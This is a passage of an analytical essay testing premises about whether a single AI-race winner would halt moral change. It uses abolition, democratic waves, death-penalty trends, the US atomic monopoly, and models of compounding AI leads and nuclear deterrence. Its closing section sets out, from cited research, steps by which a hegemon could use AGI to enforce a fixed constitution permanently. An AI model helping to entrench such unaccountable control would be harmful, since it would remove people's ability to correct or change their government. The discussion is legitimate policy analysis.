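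Dissenters were never close to a majority. They succeeded through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on the issues each cares about. The abolitionists, nicknamed the Saints by their opponents, agreed with each other about little except slavery, so they had no other votes to trade. Politicians supported them anyway because doing so made a government look responsive or helped it win elections. In 1792, more people signed petitions against the slave trade than had elected Parliament. Conservatives found abolition easier to concede than wider voting rights because most of its effects fell overseas.

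After the franchise widened in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters. The two main parties were usually 4 to 16 points apart, so neither could safely ignore the Dissenters. When the Whig government proposed in 1841 to admit slave-grown sugar on equal terms, thirty-three of its own members deserted it, and the government fell.

On this account, competition between political parties drove the moral change that premise 1 attributes to competition between states. Kaufmann and Pape found that foreign campaigners gave the British movement almost no help after its earliest years. They may understate international influences, since Brown's evidence suggests that the American war made abolition politically useful. But the war can't explain why British governments continued the campaign in the 1840s, when ending it would have pleased France and the United States. Close elections explain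 that better. A hegemon that held no elections, or whose ruling party always won them, would not face this pressure.

British dominance spread empire as well as abolition. Kaufmann and Pape say the abolitionists' plans for freed Africans are better described as cultural imperialism than as respect for equals. Britain bombarded Lagos in 1851 and annexed it ten years later, each time citing the suppression of the slave trade, and European governments later used the same cause to justify dividing up Africa. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against treating the naval campaign as a heroic legend and advises liberals to use force sparingly.

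The same navy had served slavery a few years earlier. In 1793 Britain invaded the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, with the support of planters who wanted to keep their slaves. French officials there freed the slaves that year, partly because they needed soldiers against Britain and Spain. If Britain had already dominated the Caribbean, the colony's slave revolt, the largest in history, might have failed. A dominant power spreads whatever its own politics has produced, and Britain had not yet adopted abolition in 1793.

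### Waves of reform after a sudden shift in power

In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that many twentieth-century changes of regime came in waves that followed "hegemonic shocks", sudden rises and falls of great powers. In his theory, the rising power's type of government then becomes more common around the world, and the declining power's becomes rarer.

He identifies three mechanisms. A rising power may impose its institutions by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. It may offer trade and aid to governments that adopt them, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Or it may do very little while others imitate it. Imitation depends on information about which institutions work. In ordinary times every government claims that its system works, and foreigners can't easily tell whether a country's success comes from its institutions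 or from luck. When a war or depression ruins one great power and spares another, it seems to show which country has the better institutions.

| Shock | Who gained or lost | Wave that followed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | The United States and its allies defeated the German-led empires | New democracies across Europe | Most failed within twenty years |
| Great Depression | Nazi Germany gained prestige and the United States lost it | Fascist movements and dictatorships | Allied armies ended most of it by 1945 |
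| Second World War | The United States and the Soviet Union both rose | Competing democratic and communist waves | Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 |
| End of the Cold War | The Soviet Union declined and the United States had no equal | New democracies in Eastern Europe, Africa and elsewhere | Many stalled or reversed |

The fascist wave shows most clearly that these contests don't select for goodness. The Depression discredited the American model, while Germany cut unemployment from about six million in 1932 to about one million by 1937. Governments and movements from Romania to Brazil borrowed from fascism, and Germany expanded its trade with south-eastern Europe on terms that made its neighbours dependent. According to Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), more than half of the world's democracies broke down during the 1930s. In *Roundtable,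 Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Gunitsky's book, Kyle Lascurettes points out that Germany never overtook the United States in power during those years, and asks whether foreigners can badly misjudge how well a regime is doing. They did misjudge Germany, where much of the recovery came from rearming for a war that destroyed the regime.

Gunitsky's earlier article, *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), reports statistical tests in which shifts in power among leading states help to explain waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after accounting for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbouring countries. This evidence is useful but limited, because the twentieth century had only four such shocks and each was unusual.

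The last shock, the Soviet collapse, is especially hard to interpret. David Edelstein asks in the roundtable whether domestic reform can cause a shock as well as result from one. Mikhail Gorbachev was already loosening Communist rule when Soviet power collapsed, so political reform helped to produce the shock that supposedly produced reform elsewhere. The democratic trend also began before 1991. Portugal, Spain and much of Latin America left dictatorship in the 1970s and 1980s, during the Cold War.

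Gunitsky also explains why democratic waves recede. A shock briefly creates strong pressure for reform, and even countries without the parties, courts or popular support to sustain democracy adopt it. Many of them revert when the pressure fades. In a 2017 post for The Page 99 Test, a site where authors discuss one page of their books, he says failure is "baked" into democratic waves from the start. Norway's parliament likewise dropped its unfinished reforms once the fear of revolution had passed.

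His theory attributes waves to sudden changes in rank among great powers, so a hegemon that could never lose its position would produce one last wave. That supports premise 4, but an end to these shocks may also be welcome, given what happened in the 1930s.

### Democracy since 1991

American dominance did help democracy in one way that rivalry had obstructed. Although competition for legitimacy during the Cold War had pushed the United States to desegregate its schools, competition for allies had led it to support anticommunist dictators such as Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire. A threat to cut off their aid was hardly credible, because they might have turned to Moscow. In November 1991 Western donors suspended new aid to Kenya, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties. The political scientist Thad Dunning (2004) found that foreign aid to African countries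 had a small positive association with democracy after the Cold War but not during it.

The longest comparable record comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that combines the judgements of thousands of experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives its latest figures, which run to the end of 2025.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 |
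|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more democratic | 73 in 1992 | 18 |
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 in 2005 | 44 |
| Democracies | 95 in 2016 | 87 |
| Liberal democracies | 45 in 2009 | 31 |
| Share of people living in democracies | 50 percent in 2005 | 26 percent |
| Countries where free expression had improved over ten years | 52 in 2000 | 11 |
| Countries where free expression had declined over ten years | 5 in 2000 | 44 |

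In this classification, a liberal democracy has free and fair elections, as well as courts and a legislature that restrain the government. The world still has far more democracies than the 36 that Nord and colleagues count for 1975, but the growth in their number in the early 1990s did not last.

The decline also began too early to be explained by the loss of American dominance alone. By 2012 the number of countries becoming more democratic had already fallen to 18, while the United States still accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending. This fits Gunitsky's view that the shock mattered more than the dominance that followed it. It also fits the idea that democracy depends on who is strongest at home. After communism fell, democrats were stronger in the Czech lands and the old rulers were stronger in Turkmenistan, so the two countries ended up at opposite ends of the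 scale from democracy to dictatorship under the same superpower.

The decline looks worse by some measures than by others. Much of the fall in the share of people living in democracies comes from India, which V-Dem now classes as an autocracy, though Our World in Data notes that another leading source still counts it as a democracy. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show much less decline than expert ratings do, and that experts may have become more pessimistic. Other democracy indexes also show a decline.

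The dominant power changed too. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years, and they put its level of democracy in 2025 back at its 1965 level. They find that Congress became much less able to restrain the president, though elections remained stable. Readers may dispute that judgement, but nobody can rule out such a change in advance. Countries that disliked the new American direction could still keep their own institutions, and 31 liberal democracies remained. A singleton that moved in the same direction could take every country with it.

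### Abolishing the death penalty without American help

Much of the world has abolished the death penalty since 1991, while the United States, the leading power, has kept it. *Death penalty in 2025* (Amnesty International, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 113 countries had abolished it for all crimes and 145 had done so in law or practice. Only 16 countries had abolished it completely in 1977, and fewer than fifty had by 1991, so more countries abolished it under American primacy than in all the years before. People who think murderers deserve to die won't call this progress, but it is plainly moral change on a large scale.

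European governments did much more than the United States to spread the abolition of the death penalty. From the mid-1990s the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, required new members to stop executions, and many post-communist states wanted to join. This was the kind of inducement Gunitsky describes, but it came from allies of the United States and promoted a norm the United States rejected. American executions rose from 25 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, and for the seventeenth year running no other country in the Americas executed anyone.

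Embarrassment before foreigners and the example of countries that managed without executions influenced the United States even when it had no equal in power. In 2005 the Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of eighteen. The majority based its decision on the American constitution but observed that the United States was alone in officially allowing the practice, and said the opinion of other countries supported its conclusion. In 2011 the European Union restricted exports of a drug used in lethal injections, and several American states had to look for substitutes.

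Not every country has followed the trend. Amnesty International's *Death sentences and executions 2025* records 2,707 executions in 2025, up 78 percent from the year before, excluding the thousands Amnesty believes China carried out. Seventeen countries carried out all the recorded executions. Governments could decide for themselves whether to execute prisoners, and while most stopped, a few continued.

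### What neither power could prevent

These examples depend on limits to British and American power. Neither country could stop people from escaping to another government's protection. In 1841 enslaved people on the American ship *Creole* seized it and sailed to the Bahamas, where more than a hundred of them gained their freedom. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had exposed secret American surveillance programmes, avoided arrest by staying in Russia. The Bahamas belonged to Britain, the dominant power of the day, while Russia was beyond American control, but both refuges existed because governments disagreed about whom to protect.

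Opposition at home also survived. Britain suppressed many reform societies during the wars with France but left alone the religious groups on which abolitionists relied. If ministers had been able to break up those groups as easily as the political clubs, the campaign might have ended in the 1790s. American courts, newspapers and voters likewise restrained American governments after 1991. The two cases show that one power's dominance alone need not stop moral change. This weakens premise 4 for any winner of the AI race that leaves foreign states independent and its own critics free. Two cases can't establish how often a winner would do so, and neither Britain nor America had machines that could put down dissent.

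Eastern Europe under Soviet control is a closer precedent for that kind of power, though only a regional one. People there still wanted change. Hungarians rose in 1956, Czechoslovak Communists tried to liberalise in 1968, and about ten million Poles joined the Solidarity trade union in 1980 and 1981. Soviet troops crushed the first two movements, and Poland's government, under Soviet pressure, imposed martial law to suppress the third. Communist governments fell across the region only after Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer save them. He did so partly because the Soviet economy was falling behind the West's, a pressure that Caplan expected a totalitarian world state to escape.

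## The American atomic monopoly and whether an AI lead would be decisive

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. This monopoly is the nearest precedent for premise 3, which holds that AI could give one actor a lasting decisive advantage. The monopoly did not lead to American conquest or world government, and Soviet troops took control of Eastern Europe while it lasted.

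### A small and secret arsenal

The American atomic arsenal was much smaller than most people assumed. According to declassified figures, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in 1947, fifty in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a crew of about forty needed roughly two days to assemble one. In 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them. President Truman was visibly shocked in April 1947 when David Lilienthal, the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told him how few weapons were ready for use.

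The Soviet Union had no bomb, but its army was far larger than any in Western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about twelve million people in 1945 to about one and a half million by mid-1947. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the air force's plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the bombing to force a surrender, and it thought Soviet troops could still overrun much of Western Europe and the Middle East.

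The United States also won few concessions in negotiations by having the bomb. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had hoped it would make the Soviet government easier to deal with. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it probably made Stalin more careful about starting a war, but less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened. In 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

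### Threats, and an offer

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet troops left Berlin and eastern Germany.

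The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the monopoly to produce a world government. In a 1946 article on the prevention of war, he argued that the Soviet Union should be pressed to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He expected Stalin to give way. Like Bostrom, he thought a single authority could end arms races that rivals could not end themselves, and that several powers with atomic bombs would sooner or later use them on each other. Newspapers reported a speech he gave in 1948 as a call for war before the Soviet Union had the bomb. He later denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview, when he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, he admitted it and said he did not repent.

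Russell's view challenges premise 5, since he judged a world of rival atomic powers worse than a world government founded on a threat. Nuclear powers have so far avoided the war he predicted, though there have been enough near misses that luck may be part of the reason.

The American government instead offered to give up its bombs once international controls were working. In March 1946 a committee led by Lilienthal and Dean Acheson proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Any such plant run by a national government would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out its purpose. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added a rule that no country could use its veto to escape punishment.

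The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States had to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Assadi's two countries have much the same problem, because they can't safely divide territory when one may use its share to take the rest. That December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the negotiations had ended by 1949.

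On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents details of the design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two, but its engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. American intelligence badly misjudged their progress. On 20 September, more than two weeks after an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

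### Why the monopoly did not become world rule

For most of its four-year atomic monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to be confident of defeating the Soviet Union, let alone of governing it afterwards. Even in 1949, its advantage was not decisive by the Harmon committee's estimate.

Lack of means can't fully explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it was ahead, because the American lead in numbers grew after the monopoly ended. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 200, few of which could have reached American cities. Truman said publicly in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and the Eisenhower administration considered the idea and rejected it. European allies would have suffered most from a Soviet counterattack, and American voters had just been through a world war. The outcome therefore depended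 partly on who held the lead, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done with the same monopoly.

The rivalry with Moscow survived, so American diplomats still felt pressure over segregated schools. If Russell's plan had worked, the Justice Department would have had no such rivalry to cite in 1952.

The United States also could not use its first atomic bombs to extend its lead, because having a bomb does not make the next one faster to build. People who expect an AI lead to be decisive usually think that AI, by contrast, can speed up the development of more AI.

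### A lead that feeds on itself

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares superintelligence to atomic weapons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country can fall behind in one or two ordinary military technologies and make up for it elsewhere, but that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate everyone who lacks it, because the leader will have billions of automated scientists and engineers. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* is more cautious. It considers a weapon that could disable an enemy's command systems possible, and adds that superintelligence might instead shift the balance of power by speeding up industry.

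MacAskill's argument from accelerating growth depends less on any particular weapon. In his Forethought essay, he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others even if no small group seizes control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) attributes the acceleration to AI's growing contribution to research. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once it does about as much as people do, total research effort would grow at something like the AI rate. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

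To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. At that pace, the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests would have lasted about five months. But this assumes that Soviet physicists, builders and spies would also have worked ten times as fast. If only the United States had sped up, and the Soviet programme had still taken four years, American technology would have reached about the level of 1985 by the time Stalin tested his first bomb.

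Invented numbers illustrate the same point. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level of capability exactly four months later. If the leader's capability doubles n times in those four months, the leader is 2ⁿ times as capable as the follower.

| Time capability takes to double | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 |
| 6 months | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 2.5 |
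| 1 month | 16 |
| 1 week | about 170,000 |

If doubling times keep shrinking, the ratio keeps growing, even though the follower is never more than four months behind. To hold the ratio at 1.26 when capability doubles every month, the follower would need to cut its lag to about ten days. So the dispute over premise 3 is largely about whether copying would speed up as much as invention.

The illustration does not define "capability". Sixteen times the capability might mean sixteen times as many equally good researchers, which would be useful but not extraordinary, or it might mean something with no human equivalent. The growth must also stop eventually. When the leader runs out of things to discover, its doublings slow and the follower can catch up.

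There is no clear sign yet that doubling times are shrinking, so MacAskill's argument rests on a forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI systems into one Capabilities Index, finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This is weak evidence against him, because the systems' abilities could be growing faster than their test scores.

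### Outgrowing everyone else

A country that led in AI might gain a decisive advantage without threatening or attacking anyone, or breaking an international rule, if its economy came to produce nearly everything. Tom Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

In recent history, economies have doubled in size about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce the output to build still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

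He models the process with a hyperbolic equation, in which output rises towards infinity by a fixed date:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. If two countries obey this equation with the same k and one starts twice as large, the larger economy will be six times the size of the other when it has grown fivefold, and 51 times the size when it has grown fiftyfold. No real economy can follow the equation to the end, but the gap becomes very wide long before that.

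The first difficulty is that countries that trade grow as one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries unless it first produced more than half. Davidson thinks it could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain would give the United States about 70 percent. A quarter share cannot literally rise eightfold, but the figure makes sense if American output grows from a third of everyone else's to eight-thirds of it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

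No country makes everything it needs. The machines that print advanced chips come from ASML, a Dutch company. Davidson answers that a country leading in AI could loosen its trade ties gradually, or accept a brief economic loss. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover.

He also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being left behind themselves. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can leave the other 25 behind. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

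A company could in principle do the same, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, whose stock he puts at about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion of factories and robots, it would have to double them every month for nine months. He first guessed that such capital would take about a year to double after AGI, but later noted that faster doubling looked more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software. A government would have strong reasons to step in long before the nine months were up.

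In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. Sytsma models two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap tends to close by itself as knowledge spreads, but each can also widen the others. Better AI is easier to put to use, developers learn from wide use how to improve it, and the income from that use pays for more hardware.

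A simplified version with two gaps shows how the follower can fall further behind even while knowledge leaks to it. Suppose the gaps in quality and use start out equal, and each would shrink by 10 percent a year on its own but also widens every year by 20 percent of the other's size. Both gaps then grow by 10 percent a year. If the 20 percent were only 5 percent, both would shrink by 5 percent a year.

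Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some leads faded and others grew enormously. A follower that acted while the gap was small did much better than one that acted later. The results show which conditions matter but not how likely dominance is. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under its owners' control.

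### Nuclear weapons and the weaker side

The political scientist James Fearon argues that none of this would let the leading state conquer a nuclear power. His chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) starts with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea does. Yet North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and American superiority has not stopped it from building more of them. Before nuclear weapons, a state that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive.

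A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome, and a regime fighting for survival will usually care more.

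To escape this, an AI leader would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons in a surprise attack, or block nearly all the weapons the rival fired. A surprise attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse in full, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could give its owner a reliable estimate of success. The defender can add decoys cheaply, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and use printed code tables. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, he notes, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

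A perfect missile shield would be even harder to build, and a rival could get round it. Drug smugglers regularly get large cargoes past border controls, and Fearon thinks states could bring in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he objects to arguments that grant AI any power consistent with the laws of physics, because no policy could protect anyone from such an AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.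 Their reply is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but not a reason to think that any particular method of disarming a rival would work.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view to Fearon's, and points out that military planners have long considered strikes aimed at crippling an enemy's nuclear forces. Who is right may depend on timing. Fearon's countermeasures are mostly simple, but he accepts that politics and bureaucracy would affect how quickly a threatened state built them. A state with ten years' warning could probably keep its deterrent, but one whose rival made forty years of progress in four might not know which weakness to repair.

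A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds. This is right about conquest, but Fearon's argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons or a dependable ally that has them, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. He also says AI could help its owner win territory that a nuclear rival didn't consider vital.

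Deterrence can preserve a country's independence without preserving its influence. North Korea is independent, but few people want to move there, and comparison with it puts no government under pressure to improve its conduct. If China or the United States fell as far behind the other as North Korea is behind South Korea, it could still deter an invasion, but it would have much less power to attract migrants, offer third countries an alternative, or frighten the leader into reform. A state that didn't fear conquest might therefore lose most of the six channels of rivalry, though it would keep the important power to run its own society differently for as long as its government lasted.

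### Spies, copies and factories

So far, knowledge has spread quickly enough to keep leads in AI short. Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that followers can copy what leaders had to discover. China and Japan caught up with richer countries this way during the twentieth century, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of its results made similar systems easier to build. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of a rival's commercial model (distillation), and they can buy a rival's robot and take it apart.

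Stealing an AI model is in one way easier than stealing the atomic bomb. Fuchs could pass on drawings, but Soviet engineers still had to make the plutonium. The core of an AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model. The thief still needs chips and electricity to run it on a large scale, so a shortage of hardware can limit a rival today somewhat as a shortage of uranium did in the 1940s. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

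The best reply comes from a commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The commenter says that leaking, spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace, so they would matter less if the leader progressed very fast. Breaking into the leader's computers would also become harder as its defences improved. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The argument holds if copying stays at today's speed, but followers would also have AI and could use it to copy faster.

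Companies also have commercial reasons to spread technology abroad. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and Davidson expects American companies to compete to sell AI labour to other countries. A superintelligent system might instruct workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose income and perhaps customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An American-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian states, and limits on chip exports are already a step towards it. A small group that had seized power might also make it.

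This gives premise 3 an awkward condition, because a free society with many competing firms would find it harder to keep its discoveries at home than a tightly controlled one would. A lasting lead might therefore be most likely under a government that tightly controls its society, which is the kind people would least want to have one.

Physical work would also slow the leader. In Perry World House's volume, Fearon gives the example of an AI that designs a brilliant swarm of military drones. People would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details, and train soldiers to use the new weapons. Organisations are slow at this because their members disagree and hide information from one another. A workforce made up entirely of AI systems and robots might avoid some of these delays, but people would have to build the first one by ordinary means.

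### The gaps in 2026

Current measurements show a modest American lead but differ on its size. Epoch AI uses its index to estimate how many months Chinese models are behind. Stanford University's AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), gives the performance gap as a percentage, as do Bloomberg Intelligence's figures from 5 October, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The American standards institute NIST tested a DeepSeek model in April, according to Inc. Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a wide range of tests.

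| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best American and Chinese models, Stanford's 2026 report | 2.7 percent | Caixin Global |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About eight months | Inc. Russia |
| Anthropic's best model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the LiveBench test, September 2026 | 83.4 against 81.1, or about 3 percent | The Business Times |
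| Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, autumn 2026 | 65 against 47 | Tom's Hardware |
| Best closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | Four months on average, or 8 index points | Epoch AI |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to it. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the last row overlaps with the others, but it matters separately for premise 3. The United States never made working atomic bombs available to everyone four months after building them, whereas a small country can now download a model only a few months behind the best, although it may not have the chips to run many copies.

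The two sets of results from the autumn point in opposite directions. Bloomberg Intelligence says that the gap has fallen to a record low, from about 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. Tom's Hardware reports that it may widen to nine months, because the American government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American firms are making distillation harder. Artificial Analysis also recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese scores slightly. On LiveBench, only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese, though the best of them came close to the top score. A reader's view of who is winning could therefore depend on which test they looked at.

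Even an accurate test score would not measure power. Scores have no natural unit, so a model that scores 3 percent lower is not 3 percent less useful. A two-point gap might make no practical difference, or it might separate a system that can run a research project alone from one that can't. Public rankings also leave out models that companies are using internally but haven't yet released.

Power depends on what a country can do with its AI, so Sytsma's model treats the quality of AI, how widely a country uses it, and the country's hardware as separate factors. The United States leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion by Stanford's count, while China leads in robots and in highly cited research papers. In one test in the Stanford report, robots succeeded in only about 12 percent of real-world tasks, so neither country could yet turn better software directly into factories or armies.

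In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could risk slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian infers an unstated one, that a bigger lead is always better, from the range of American policies meant to slow China's progress. She attributes this view partly to fear, and argues that people treat China's plans and resources as if they were achievements.

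The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months. Its average lead over China in AI since 2023 has been about seven months. At the present pace of AI progress, that is too short to rebuild an economy or an army around a better model. It would be long enough only if AI capability began to double in weeks and China could not copy American advances any faster than it does now.

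## A constitution enforced by AI

According to premise 4, if one power got far enough ahead in AI to overcome every rival, internal sources of change would not make up for the loss of those rivals. History can't fully test this, because every government so far has depended on people who aged, died and sometimes disobeyed. Several writers have therefore tried to work out what a government could do if machines ran its courts, police and army.

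### Why totalitarian states have not lasted

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, Bryan Caplan, whom Somin and Assadi both cite, asked whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly brief because totalitarian rule is bound to be, or because the world was lucky. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China turned towards markets after Mao died.

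In extracts from a draft on Econlib (2005), he describes a dilemma that such regimes face only while they have rivals. A totalitarian state survives if each leader hands power to someone just as committed. But a state with freer and richer rivals will fall dangerously behind unless its future leaders learn about them. What those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, visited Italy and France as a rising official in the 1970s, and wrote in his memoirs that the trips shook his belief in the superiority of the Soviet system.

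A world regime would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could raise its future leaders in ignorance of any alternative. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. In an extract on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork.

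It isn't clear how much succession matters. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in some other way first. But totalitarian regimes are rare, so an average over all dictators may be a poor guide to them.

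Caplan has also made remarks that seem to weaken his point about outside example. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the rulers forbid citizens to learn foreign languages so that nobody will discover that foreigners are ordinary people. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan suggests that these rulers are paranoid and that contact with foreigners would not seriously endanger them. The two views are consistent if foreign example mainly influences the few people who will one day run the state. In another Econlib post, he says the Soviet Union would still exist if Gorbachev had been a self-confident Stalinist.

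### Storing what the founders meant

AI could solve the problem of succession by making successors unnecessary. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill summarises Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument by imagining four steps a hegemon would take to fix a constitution permanently.

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce the constitution, or build all police and military AIs to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
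3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AIs in service still have the goals they started with.

The first step preserves much more than a written text can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that we can't know what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. An AI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with a constitution's founders could say what they would have wanted in a case they never imagined. If scientists learn to run a copy of a human brain as software, copies of the founders could answer directly.

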